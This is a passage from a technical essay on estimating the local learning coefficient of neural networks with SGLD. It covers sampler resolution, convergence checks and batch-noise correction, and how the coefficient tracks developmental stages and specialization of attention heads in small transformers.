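| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |

None of these rows includes sampling error. The estimate is about 0.75 at one setting and 1.0 at another because a weakly constrained direction is hard to distinguish from a free one at low resolution. When nβμ/γ is far below one in every direction, the estimate is close to ½(nβ/γ) times the trace of the Hessian. Like the trace, and unlike the exact coefficient, the estimate then depends on steepness and on the choice of coordinates.

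This affects comparisons between general and specialized mechanisms. The loss is an average over tasks, so a constraint that matters for one of M equally common tasks has 1/M of the curvature it would have if it mattered for all of them. In the earlier invented example, the general solution has λ = 40 and the specialized solution has λ = 5 per task. If each constraint has curvature 1 on the tasks it affects, the general solution's constraints have curvature 1 in the average loss and the specialized solution's have 1/M. With twenty tasks, the exact coefficients are 40 for the general solution and 100 for the specialized one.

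| nβ/γ | General solution | Specialized solution, 20 tasks | Number of tasks at which the estimates cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 4.8 | never |
| 10 | 36.4 | 33.3 | 27 |
| 100 | 39.6 | 83.3 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 99.8 | 8 |

At nβ/γ = 10, the estimates rank the two solutions in the wrong order and put the crossover at 27 tasks instead of eight. The specialized estimate also levels off as tasks are added, because it can't exceed 5nβ/γ. Real curvatures will differ from these, but as long as rarely used constraints are shallower, low resolution makes specialized solutions look simpler than they are. Comparisons of the two should therefore repeat the measurement at several values of nβ/γ to check that the ranking holds.

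### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet reach a similar conclusion from the structure of text. They treat the distribution of continuations given contexts as a matrix and decompose it into patterns called modes, ranked by singular value. For example, a pair of tokens that forms a mode by itself has a singular value equal to the square root of the pair's probability, so rarer pairs rank lower. Removing all modes below some rank leaves a simplified distribution without the rare patterns.

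Their main theorem compares the LLC estimate on the true distribution with the estimate on the simplified one. Suppose that dropping the modes changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B, everywhere the chain goes. With a constant step size, and ignoring terms that vanish with enough data, the two estimates then differ by at most

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

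where Q bounds the slope of the loss and M bounds its curvature. Both terms grow with nβ. At a higher nβ, one must therefore make A and B smaller, by keeping more modes, to obtain the same guarantee. Chen and Murfet conclude that nβ controls the resolution of the measurement, and that raising it makes the estimate count rarer pairs of tokens.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it shows that patterns below some threshold can't affect the estimate much, but not that patterns above it do. Its assumptions are also demanding. The curvature bound M must be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at the settings Chen and Murfet report for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (nβ = 10, γ = 300). They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the nearest figure they cite is a maximum of 150 for an image network with 270,000 parameters. In the quadratic formula, this condition keeps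 every direction's contribution below 1/4, half of what the exact coefficient counts. The theorem therefore covers only settings where the estimate still depends heavily on steepness. The proof also needs large batches, although SGLD is meant to work with small ones, which Chen and Murfet acknowledge as a weakness.

Chen and Murfet's account may explain an older puzzle: why estimates are stable at checkpoints that are not minima. A checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the model has learned, but not of the full loss. If the estimator can't resolve the other patterns, it effectively measures only the loss on the learned ones. Chen and Murfet don't claim to have settled the matter. A strong pull toward w* would also stabilize the estimate, whatever the model had learned, so stability alone doesn't support their explanation. Checking whether the estimate stays stable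 as γ falls would be a better test.

### A calibration in practice

Carroll and colleagues, for example, chose these settings for their 2.65-million-parameter regression transformers by trying a grid of values for the step size η and for nβ on a few training runs and checkpoints. They plotted the estimate against η and looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the highest nβ, to get as near as possible to n/log n, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short.

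They settled on nβ = 30, η = 0.00005, γ = 0.01 and batches of 1,024 sequences. For each checkpoint they ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. (The SGLD update in their appendix has the signs of the gradient and the pull reversed and half the usual pull. Taken literally it would move the chain uphill, so anyone repeating the work should use the update given above.)

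They then checked whether the chains had settled:

- The Geweke test compares the average over the first tenth of the retained steps with the average over the last half, in units of the variation expected by chance. Values between −2 and 2 are acceptable. Most chains were far outside this range.
- The relative difference between the same two averages was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22.
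- The loss traces looked flat for most runs, but not for the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks, which were still underconverged.

They also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each. It is a weaker check here than in ordinary statistics, because all eight chains start from the same point and could agree only because none has moved far from it.

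Carroll and colleagues disregarded the Geweke values because the test reacts to drift too small to matter in practice. That is reasonable if the drift is nearly over, but a small drift can mean that some directions are settling very slowly. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss trace can mean the estimate is significantly too low.

The quadratic case shows how large the hidden error can be. Suppose the loss has a hundred directions of curvature 10 and ten of curvature 0.01, so λ = 55. At the settings above, a long enough chain would give about 54.8. After 4,000 steps, the steep directions have settled, but the shallow ones have reached only about 5% of their final contribution. The estimate is about 50, or 9% too low, even though the measured drift is under 0.2%.

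In effect, the length of the chain, rather than γ, limits how far the samples spread. The nominal value of nβ/γ is 3,000, but in the shallowest directions a chain this short behaves as if the ratio were about 5. A plateau in η doesn't rule this out if all the chains in the sweep are too short for the shallow directions, and they were shorter than the final chains. How much this matters for the regression transformers depends on their curvatures, which the calibration does not measure. But short chains may be another reason why the estimate for the specialized solution stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, besides the incomplete learning that Carroll and colleagues suspect.

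Using the same settings for every checkpoint was meant to make the comparison fair, but identical settings can produce unequal errors when the two solutions have different loss landscapes. The underconverged checkpoints are among those that represent the specialized solution. If their chains were still rising when sampling ended, the estimate for the specialized solution is too low, while the estimate for the general solution is unaffected.

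### Checks against known answers

The best test of an estimator is a network whose coefficient is known exactly. Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the loss landscape is highly degenerate. A theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives the learning coefficient from the layer widths and the rank of the product.

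The test used randomly generated networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million, with 54 to 100 experiments per class. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000. The sampling chains ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and the estimates used only the last tenth. The estimates followed the exact values across the whole range, both at the parameters that had generated the data and at parameters found by training.

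Individual estimates are less certain than this overall agreement suggests. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once per size class, and some chains diverged. Other chains had low acceptance probabilities, which they take as a sign that the estimate may be poor. The theorem also gives the lowest coefficient among all global minima, whereas they measured the coefficient at one randomly chosen minimum. They don't expect it to vary much between minima in these networks, but they aren't certain.

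A larger limitation of this test is that its settings differ from those used for transformers. The linear networks had datasets of 100,000 to a million samples, which put nβ between about 8,700 and 72,000, and γ was 1. The regression transformers had nβ = 30. The test shows that the estimator works at high nβ with long chains, but not that it works at the transformer settings. Running the same linear networks at nβ = 10 or 30, with chains of a few thousand steps, would show how much accuracy the estimator loses at those settings.

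Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with MALA on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and SGLD was much faster. This suggests that using small batches caused little error in this network. But the comparison can't reveal an error that both samplers share, and the exact coefficient is unknown. Consistency across training runs is even weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. Ten language models with 3.4 million parameters each, trained from different starting points, had nearly the same estimated coefficient, but this would also happen if the settings biased every estimate equally.

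Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, derive an exact value for a part of a transformer. An attention head decides where to look using two matrices, the query and key matrices, each with d rows and k columns. Only the product of the first with the transpose of the second affects the output. One can therefore multiply the query matrix by any invertible k × k matrix and undo the change in the key matrix, which leaves k² of the 2dk parameters free. If the product has the full rank k and the data reveal every change in it, the coefficient is

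λ = (2dk − k²)/2

For d = 64 and k = 16, the coefficient is 896, compared with 1,024 if all the parameters were constrained. The derivation assumes that only these two matrices vary and that a teacher network of the same form generated the training labels. An estimator that fails to return 896 in this setting can't be trusted on a real head of the same size. Passing would be only a first step, because at full rank the loss is quadratic in the constrained directions. A teacher whose product has a lower rank is a harder test because it creates higher-order degeneracy.

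### Sloping losses and batch noise

Suppose that the checkpoint is not a minimum, and the loss around it is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature. The samples then slide downhill until the pull toward w* balances the slope. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that the usual estimate is in this case

λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a gradient of length 1 contributes about −0.33 to the estimate, and one of length 10 contributes about −33. Lowering γ to 3 makes these contributions a hundred times as large. A large γ therefore reduces the effect of the gradient, but it also reduces the effect of weak constraints. In a real checkpoint, both the gradient and the constraints contribute, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that the gradient is unimportant.

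*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects to SGLD-based estimators partly for this reason. It says that the localizing term is ad hoc away from a minimum and that the chains need many epochs to settle. Its alternative method estimates a local volume from a few samples and can measure the divergence between two networks' outputs instead of the loss.

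Cai instead estimates λ from the variance of the loss. The gamma distribution from the volume law has a variance of λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. This method doesn't need the baseline loss L_n(w*), because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance. At finite temperature, the variance and the mean give different estimates. In the three-direction example at nβ/γ = 100, the variance gives 0.62 and the mean gives 0.745.

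Batch noise affects the two routes differently. The loss on a random batch is sometimes above the full loss and sometimes below it, so the errors cancel when losses are averaged. But they increase the variance, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies that increase. Cai therefore evaluates the loss on several independent batches at each retained parameter setting, uses the spread among them to estimate how much the noise adds to the variance, and subtracts that amount. For any given path of the chain, the corrected value is an unbiased estimate of the variance that noiseless losses would have along that path.

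Cai applied the method to five small networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. At epoch 40, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks, but the corrected measure fell until the middle of training and then rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength. The noise therefore affected the apparent trend over training as well as the size of the estimates.

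The correction does not fix a chain that samples from the wrong distribution because its steps are too large or its gradients too noisy. It also does not remove the effect of a slope, which adds (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ to the variance estimate and subtracts the same amount from the other estimate. The late rise could therefore reflect new constraints, a steeper slope or both. Because a slope moves the two estimates in opposite directions, comparing them at the same checkpoint can help distinguish these explanations.

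### Visible signs of failure

Several problems show up in the chains or in a sweep over the settings:

- The loss grows without limit or becomes undefined. The step size is too large for the steepest direction, so one should reduce it and run the chain longer.
- The estimate is negative. The chain has found parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, either because the checkpoint was not a minimum or because the chain has left for another solution. Smaller steps, shorter chains and a larger γ all make this rarer, but they also reduce how much of the landscape the chain explores.
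- The loss is still rising after burn-in. The estimate is probably too low, and its final value can't be inferred from the size of the drift. Doubling the chain length is a more direct check.
- The estimate changes steadily with the step size and has no plateau. Either the smaller steps leave the chain too little time to spread or the larger ones cause numerical errors, and no value in the sweep is reliable.
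- The gradient at the checkpoint is large. One can compute (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ on the full dataset and compare it with the estimate. If the two are similar in size, the estimate says little about constraints.

Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases and reducing the step size while lengthening the chain. In their experiments on image networks, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They report that such estimates were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. But if failures are more common for one kind of solution than another, removing them biases the comparison, so a study should report how many estimates it discarded for each kind.

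## How the coefficient changes over a transformer's training

Estimating the LLC at many checkpoints of one training run produces a curve, which can rise or fall while the loss steadily decreases. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues computed such curves for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other was a regression model with about 50,000. They used the curves to divide training into stages, then looked for what each model had learned in each stage. The experiments show that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model, but they don't show that one causes the other. The "and" in the paper's title therefore fits the evidence better than "Drives", which an earlier version used in its place.

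### Dividing training at plateaus

Because a Bayesian learner switches abruptly between solutions, λ stays constant between the switches. Hoogland and colleagues suppose that training may pause in a similar way, and that a plateau in the LLC curve therefore marks the boundary between two stages. They find plateaus in three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a curve through noisy points.
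2. Compute the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step. The LLC changes more slowly later in training, as the loss does, and the logarithm corrects for this.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero. Also mark one where the slope comes close to zero without crossing it, if its absolute value is at a local minimum and below a chosen threshold.

These steps need no human judgment once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold. But the threshold matters for two of the four boundaries between each model's five stages. At these two, the curve pauses and then continues in the same direction, so a stricter threshold could merge the stages on either side. Using time instead of its logarithm could also move or remove these pauses, but it would not move the other two boundaries, which are a peak and a trough of the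 curve.

Each model was trained five times, with different starting points and data orders. All five language models went through the first four stages, and the procedure divided the last stage further in three of them. The five regression models went through the same five stages with little variation. So the stages are not an accident of one run, although an error caused by the sampler's settings could recur in every run.

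For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which revealed only one of the four boundaries. The curvature and the LLC rose together early in the second stage. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell, but the LLC kept rising for another 20,000 steps, so the LLC curve doesn't just measure curvature. This comparison matters because nβ/γ was only 5, low enough for steepness to affect the estimates. Showing that the LLC puts the boundaries in the right places would still require separate evidence of what the models learned.

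### From token pairs to induction heads

The language model has two layers of attention heads, no multilayer perceptrons, and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
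| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Not identified |

To identify what formed in LM1, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each pair of tokens appeared consecutively in the training data and compared the model's predictions with these frequencies. The match was closest around the end of LM1, when the cross-entropy between the two was 0.3 nats above its lowest possible value.

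The evidence for LM2 comes from two tests. Erasing the model's information about position barely changed the loss before LM2 but raised it from then on. The other test used 1,000 common sequences of each length that GPT-2 treats as single tokens. For example, "Linux" is one token for GPT-2 but three for the small model. During LM2, the loss on the last token of three- and four-token sequences fell sharply relative to the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

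In tests on random sequences of tokens, where memorized phrases are of no use, two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token over stages LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, which completed the induction circuit. At the same time, the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th, so the model was making better use of earlier tokens.

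Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads had already begun to read from first-layer heads, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed, so a stage boundary doesn't mark when a circuit starts to form. The order of the stages is still plausible because, as Hoogland and colleagues point out, earlier work found the same progression across fully trained models of different depths. Models with no attention layers learn token pairs, and models with one attention layer learn three-token patterns that can have a gap in the middle.

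The LLC rose both when the model formed specialized mechanisms, such as tables of token pairs and common phrases, and when it formed the induction circuit, which is a general mechanism. It rose by 49 over LM1 and LM2, when the model learned the token pairs and phrases, and by less than 9 when the induction heads appeared. These figures do not show that induction adds less to the LLC than memorized phrases do, because the foundations of the induction circuit formed in LM2 and each figure is the net effect of everything that changed during the period it covers.

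The estimates also have low resolution. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction of curvature 1 adds only 0.09 to the estimate in the quadratic case, while it adds 0.5 to the exact coefficient. So one can't convert a rise of 9 in the estimate into a number of newly constrained directions.

The figures allow a rough check of the free energy formula, which requires each successive transition to add more λ per unit of loss removed. Because LM3 lowered both the loss and the LLC, a Bayesian learner would skip the solution at the end of LM2, so LM2 and LM3 count as one transition. The ratios are 11 for LM1, 15 for LM2 and LM3 together, 22 for LM4 and 5 for LM5. The first three increase, as the formula requires. The last is much too low, but the estimates were noisy late in training, and what changed in LM5 is unknown.

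### A regression model that becomes narrower

The regression model receives up to eight examples generated by a hidden task vector of four numbers, and predicts the output for each input from the examples before it. Each training sequence uses a newly drawn task, so there is no list of tasks to memorize, unlike in the experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which a general solution forms and later disappears.

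| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learns an answer that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learns to infer the task from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It gets worse on large inputs, and weights near the output shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More weights shrink to zero, including some in earlier layers |
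| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Not identified |

In LR1 the model learned to predict values near zero, which is the best guess without looking at the examples because the average task vector is zero. To test whether the model learns the average task or merely shrinks its outputs, Hoogland and colleagues used models trained on finite lists of tasks, whose average is not exactly zero. At their closest, these models' predictions were nearer to those of the average task than to zero.

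The LLC rose most during LR2, when the model learned to use the examples. This ability is general across tasks. From about step 23,000, performance kept improving even on task vectors much larger than those typical in training.

Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, performance worsened on unusually large inputs, those drawn with more than about three times the usual variance, while the loss on typical sequences continued to fall. The model was becoming more general across tasks but less general across input sizes, so calling a model specialized is ambiguous without saying what it has specialized to.

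If generality means coping with large inputs, this is case D from the comparison of losses and coefficients. The more general solution had both the higher loss and the higher LLC, and training replaced it with a narrower one. By this definition, the LLC fell as the model became more specialized, so a fall does not always mean that a general rule is replacing special cases.

### Why the coefficient might fall

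A falling LLC might mean that a simpler mechanism is replacing a more complex one. The falls in LR3 and LR4 reverse a third of the regression model's earlier rise, while the fall in LM3 reverses only 3% of the language model's earlier rise.

These falls are unlikely to be sampling noise alone. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the regression estimates with different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2. The fall in LR4 is about ten times that size and the fall in LR3 about three times, but the rise in LR5 is smaller than one standard deviation. The fall in LM3 is small, but it occurred in all five training runs.

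A fall in the coefficient could also mean that the model kept its mechanism but stopped using some of its parameters. During LR3 and LR4, many weights in the regression model's final normalization layer went to zero, and its output came to depend on only a few dimensions, so changes to parameters that act on the other dimensions hardly affected it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

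When one matrix feeds another that has 64 outputs and stops using one of its own output dimensions, 64 parameters of the second matrix no longer matter, and λ can fall by 32. In the actual model, the collapse was less complete. For example, the weakest component of the token embedding still accounted for about 3% of the variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others. This component had already begun to weaken in LR2, when the LLC was still rising, though more slowly.

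One could test this reading by taking a checkpoint from the end of LR2 and removing the dimensions that later collapse. If the model still did regression about as well on typical inputs, its mechanism probably survived the collapse, but if it failed, the model must have reorganized its computation.

Shallower constraints would also lower an estimate at this resolution, even if their number stayed the same. This could explain part of the fall in LR3, since the curvature fell during the first part of that stage. The explanation fits LR4 less well, because the curvature began to rise at about step 120,000, just before the LLC fell by 44. Fewer but steeper constraints would fit both the rise in curvature and the fall in the LLC.

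The gradient of the loss at the checkpoint could also cause the estimate to fall. At the regression settings, the factor (nβ)²/γ in Cai's formula is about 334, so a gradient of length 0.19 would lower the estimate by 12 and one of length 0.36 would lower it by 44. For the language model, the factor is 4.7, and a gradient of length 0.58 would account for the whole fall in LM3. The gradient would have to grow during the stage to cause a fall, so testing this explanation requires measuring it at the start and end of the stage.

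Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that the fall in the LLC during LM3 may be related to interactions between heads. Possibly, the induction heads keep reading from the previous-token heads while their connections to other first-layer heads weaken, so the parameters that served those weakened connections would matter less. Even if this is right, the LLC rose by more in LM4 than it fell in LM3, so the completed circuit came with a net increase of about 7. These results don't show a general mechanism lowering the LLC by replacing specialized ones.

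Also, no theory predicts when such falls should happen. The free energy formula permits a fall, but it doesn't explain why the network reached the solution with the higher LLC first. In deep linear networks, where the theory of training is more complete, the approximation to the data becomes steadily more complex. Hoogland and colleagues consider fully explaining the stages in which the LLC falls an open problem.

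### Sorting heads that divide the numbers

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Einar and Jasmina Urdshals found that the LLC falls at the same time as the model visibly reorganizes. They trained one-layer transformers without multilayer perceptrons to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model reads an unsorted list and then outputs the numbers in order, one at a time. To produce the next number, an attention head finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it. A single head can sort the whole list, but the main model has two.

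The two-head model learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, and the LLC rose quickly. At first the heads copied partly overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers into blocks, with one head handling each block. As they did, the loss fell further and the LLC fell moderately, so the specialized arrangement was more degenerate.

The simple examples of λ give no reason to expect this fall. If two heads add their contributions to the score of the same number, as in (u + v)², there is one constraint, on the sum. There is still one constraint if one head takes over the number and the other becomes irrelevant to it. The fall would have to come from something these examples leave out, perhaps the attention pattern each head needs for the numbers it handles.

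Both specialized heads find and copy the next number in the same way, and together they cover the whole range, so their specialization doesn't make the model a collection of specialized mechanisms. The Urdshals paper also measured the loss on lists whose numbers are closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7. This loss, a measure of how well the model generalizes, did not fall when the heads divided the numbers. The paper concludes that networks are biased toward simpler and more general solutions, but this test supports only the claim about simplicity.

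In a model trained on the closely spaced lists, the heads first divided the numbers into smaller blocks. One head's share then shrank until the other head copied every number. The head that lost its share ended up slightly suppressing the copying over the whole range, which is called copy suppression. Meanwhile, the LLC kept falling and the loss on widely spaced lists rose. The model ended with a considerably lower LLC than the main model and did worse outside its training distribution.

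These two final estimates aren't directly comparable because they come from different data and sampler settings. The closely spaced model's estimates used a weaker pull toward the checkpoint (γ = 32 instead of 56). In the quadratic case, this would raise the estimate, so it wouldn't explain the lower value, but the different data might. The fall within the single run is better evidence because the data and settings stayed the same throughout.

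The main model switched to copy suppression when it was trained further on closely spaced lists, but the copy-suppressing model did not switch back when it was trained further on the ordinary lists. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that a solution with a lower LLC is harder to leave. They also point out that a head's blocks can shrink gradually as a model moves to copy suppression, whereas no equally smooth path leads back.

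Variations on the experiment show how closely the LLC follows the division of numbers:

- With one head, no division is possible, but the LLC still fell slightly. Some of the fall in the main model may therefore have another cause.
- Without weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights), the heads divided the numbers less cleanly, but the LLC still fell substantially. This model also had a low loss on closely spaced lists, of about 0.01. The penalty is therefore not necessary for the fall.
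- With some neighboring numbers swapped in the training answers, the heads did not divide the numbers and the LLC did not fall.
- With four heads, the LLC fell as the heads specialized. It fell slightly again around step 150,000, when one head took over the whole range. A fall can therefore accompany less division as well as more.

*Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, an earlier post on the same experiments, is more cautious than the paper. It reports no conclusive evidence that specialization causes the fall in the LLC, and notes that the size of the fall is not proportional to the amount of specialization. In another transformer, which learned to compute running totals, the LLC rose and then leveled off as accuracy reached 100%, and the circuits developed directly into their final form. A transformer can therefore learn an algorithm without a later simplification.

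Varying the training lists also changed which arrangement appeared. In one set of experiments, the average gap stayed between 4 and 5.2 while the variance of the gaps increased. At variances up to 6.8, one head performed nearly all of the task. Copy suppression appeared between 7.6 and 10.5, and the heads divided the numbers from 10.8 upward. More varied data led to more specialized heads, so the number of specialized heads does not reliably indicate how narrow a model's training was.

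### Reading a curve for the whole model

If the estimates are sound, a rising LLC shows that the data constrain the parameters more tightly, but not what kind of mechanism is responsible. New facts, new heuristics and a new general circuit can all raise the LLC, as the token pairs, common phrases and induction heads did in the language model. A falling LLC is just as ambiguous, since it can accompany a division of labor, the loss of unused dimensions or a narrower solution.

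The curve also shows only the net change. In the invented example from earlier, a general circuit has a coefficient of 40 and each specialized one has 5. If these coefficients add, the LLC rises by 40 when the general circuit forms and all the specialized circuits remain. If eight specialized circuits disappear, the LLC stays the same, and if twenty disappear, it falls by 60. The same general circuit forms in all three cases, so neither the direction of the curve nor the size of a jump can identify it.

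The curve is more useful for choosing which checkpoints to test for generality. Estimating the coefficient of one attention head at a time, on chosen kinds of data, also helps. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) does this for a two-layer language model.

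## Measuring single attention heads on chosen kinds of data

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. Each layer has eight attention heads. To see what individual heads contribute to the LLC, they refined the measurement by letting only some of the weights vary and by choosing the data on which to compute the loss.

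### What varies and what stays fixed

Split the trained parameters into v*, the weights of one component such as an attention head, and u*, all the other weights. Then choose a data distribution q′, which may differ from the training distribution. Keep the other weights at u*, and collect the settings of v near v* whose loss on q′ is within ε of the trained model's. If V(ε) is the volume of this set, the refined coefficient is

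λ(v*; q′) = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ] as ε goes to zero

This is the exponent of the volume law again, in the form that counts bits.

| Coefficient | Weights that vary | Weights held at their trained values | Data for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | All | None | Training distribution |
| Weight-refined | One component's | All others | Training distribution |
| Data-refined | All | None | A chosen distribution |
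| Weight- and data-refined | One component's | All others | A chosen distribution |

None of these measurements requires retraining the model. To estimate a doubly refined coefficient, researchers apply the SGLD steps only to the component's weights and compute both the gradients and the average loss on the chosen data. Wang and colleagues often call this coefficient "data-refined" too, so readers have to check whether a curve describes a head or the whole model.

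Changing the data alone revealed little. Wang and colleagues computed curves with all weights free on children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and programming languages. Most looked like the original curve shifted up or down, and only the programming languages gave a clearly different shape. The results for single heads were more informative.

A low estimate on code can mean that code constrains the head weakly or that small changes to the head's weights could lower the loss on code. The second is possible because training lowered the loss on a mixture of texts, so the loss on code alone may still have a nonzero gradient in those weights. At the settings that Wang and colleagues report (nβ = 30, γ = 200), a gradient of length 2 lowers the estimate by 18.

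The resolution is also low (nβ/γ = 0.15), so directions with curvature well below 7 count roughly in proportion to their curvature. Two heads' estimates may therefore differ because the loss curves more steeply in some directions for one head, rather than because more of its directions are constrained. Wang and colleagues expect the ordering of the heads to be correct, but don't claim that the values are accurate.

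### Heads that separate into types

Early in training, the heads' weight-refined curves were similar. They then diverged, and by the end of training, heads with the same function had curves of similar height and shape. In the table, the first digit of a head's label is its layer and the second is its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

| Type | First layer | Second layer | Function |
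|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | – | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | – | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | – | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 | Predict common sequences of tokens |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four long, that may have gaps in it. Examples are "Chamber of Commerce" and "prevent … from". Wang and colleagues also count matching brackets and pairs such as "neither … nor" as multigrams.

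To check the head types without using the LLC, Wang and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over the data. They searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and a program sorted these tokens into patterns, testing first for induction, then for matching brackets, then for sequences with gaps and finally for unbroken sequences. Brackets accounted for 98% of the tokens that depended most on head 1:5. Other heads were more mixed. For head 1:3, 43% of the tokens matched the bracket pattern and 33% were other sequences with gaps. They also read samples by hand, because the program's list of patterns was incomplete.

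Wang and colleagues then grouped the curves automatically, using each head's scores on both the training text and code. In the second layer, all four clustering methods separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, however, using two clusters put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. This head had attended to spaces early in training, which may explain its unusual curve. The agreement between curves and head types is therefore better evidence in the second layer than in the first. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and the usual statistics for checking this choice did not work well with only eight curves per layer.

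Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different starting points. Clusters fitted to the first model mostly matched the head types in the others, with a few errors, such as labeling a previous-token head as a current-token head. Two of the four models had two induction heads, and the other two had one. In some runs the LLC of the whole model did not fall during the third stage, although it had fallen in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' runs. But the scores of the multigram heads began to fall after the second stage in every run.

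Estimates at this resolution could largely follow the Hessian trace, so comparing the two provides another check. They ranked the heads similarly at the end of training, but their curves during training differed. The trace for induction head 1:6 resembled those of the multigram heads, and the traces on code were too noisy to interpret. The refined estimates therefore contain information that the trace does not show. Their final ranking of the heads also resembled the ranking from an ablation that replaces a head's output with its output on another text.

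### Induction on code and on natural language

Code often repeats variable names and syntax, which gives induction heads many sequences to continue, but it contains fewer of the phrases that multigram heads predict. Wang and colleagues therefore expected induction heads to score higher on code than on the training text, and multigram heads to score lower. Their measurements on code from GitHub agreed with both predictions.

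The measurements also distinguished the two induction heads. Their scores on the training text were nearly identical at the end of training, but on code, head 1:6 scored much higher than 1:7. Ablation supported this difference. The predictions that depended most on 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters, while those that depended most on 1:7 came more often from ordinary prose.

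The code curves also suggested that the heads formed at different times, because the curve for 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating one head at a time and tracking how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This improvement appeared around the code peak for 1:7 when 1:6 was ablated, and later, around the peak for 1:6, when 1:7 was ablated. When they measured the weights of both heads together, the curve peaked at the end of the improvement in the intact model.

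This is some of the best evidence that the scores track real changes in heads, because the ablation test measures behavior and doesn't use the LLC. The timing also shows that what looks like a single stage in the whole-model LLC curve, in which "induction forms", contains at least two events, thousands of steps apart.

### The multigram circuit

A single head can predict simple patterns with gaps, but longer or nested patterns may require heads in both layers. Wang and colleagues reasoned that heads that had stored simpler patterns would lose some of them if the model learned the longer or nested ones. They looked for this loss around the third stage (steps 6,500 to 8,500), when the two-layer model begins to behave differently from a one-layer model.

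To isolate the simpler patterns, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions in place of the real next tokens. The loss was the divergence between these predictions and the two-layer model's. A head's score on this loss should mainly reflect patterns that a one-layer model can learn. These scores resembled those on the training text at first, but began to differ around the third stage. The first-layer multigram heads' scores began to fall, while the second-layer heads' scores rose. Late in training, the second-layer multigram heads' scores also fell, but much less.

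This was unexpected, because ablation showed that the first-layer multigram heads still mattered mainly for multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, and several further tests supported this:

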